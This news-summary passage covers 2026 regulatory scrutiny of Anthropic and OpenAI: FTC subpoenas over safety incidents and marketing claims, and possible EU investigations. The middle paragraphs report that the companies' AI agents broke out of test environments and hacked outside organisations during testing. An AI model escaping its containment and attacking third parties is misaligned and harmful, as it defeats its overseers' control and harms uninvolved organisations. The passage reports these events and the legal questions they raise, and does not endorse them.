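The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) confirmed on October 15. The agency had opened the investigation that summer. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), relaying Axios' account from a person familiar with the investigation, says each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It could compare what the companies told customers with their internal records. Axios reported later in October that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

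The FTC also plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations, according to the same account. If evaluators are among them, their records could show what they told a developer and when. This might deter developers from ignoring findings, but could make them more reluctant to share sensitive information with evaluators.

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing their replies.

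Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry as the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules. The main legal dispute is whether those rules apply, because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported in October that lawyers have questioned this interpretation. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could fine a developer for poorly managing the risks of a model on the market, but might have no power under the Act when an agent attacks a real company during a test.
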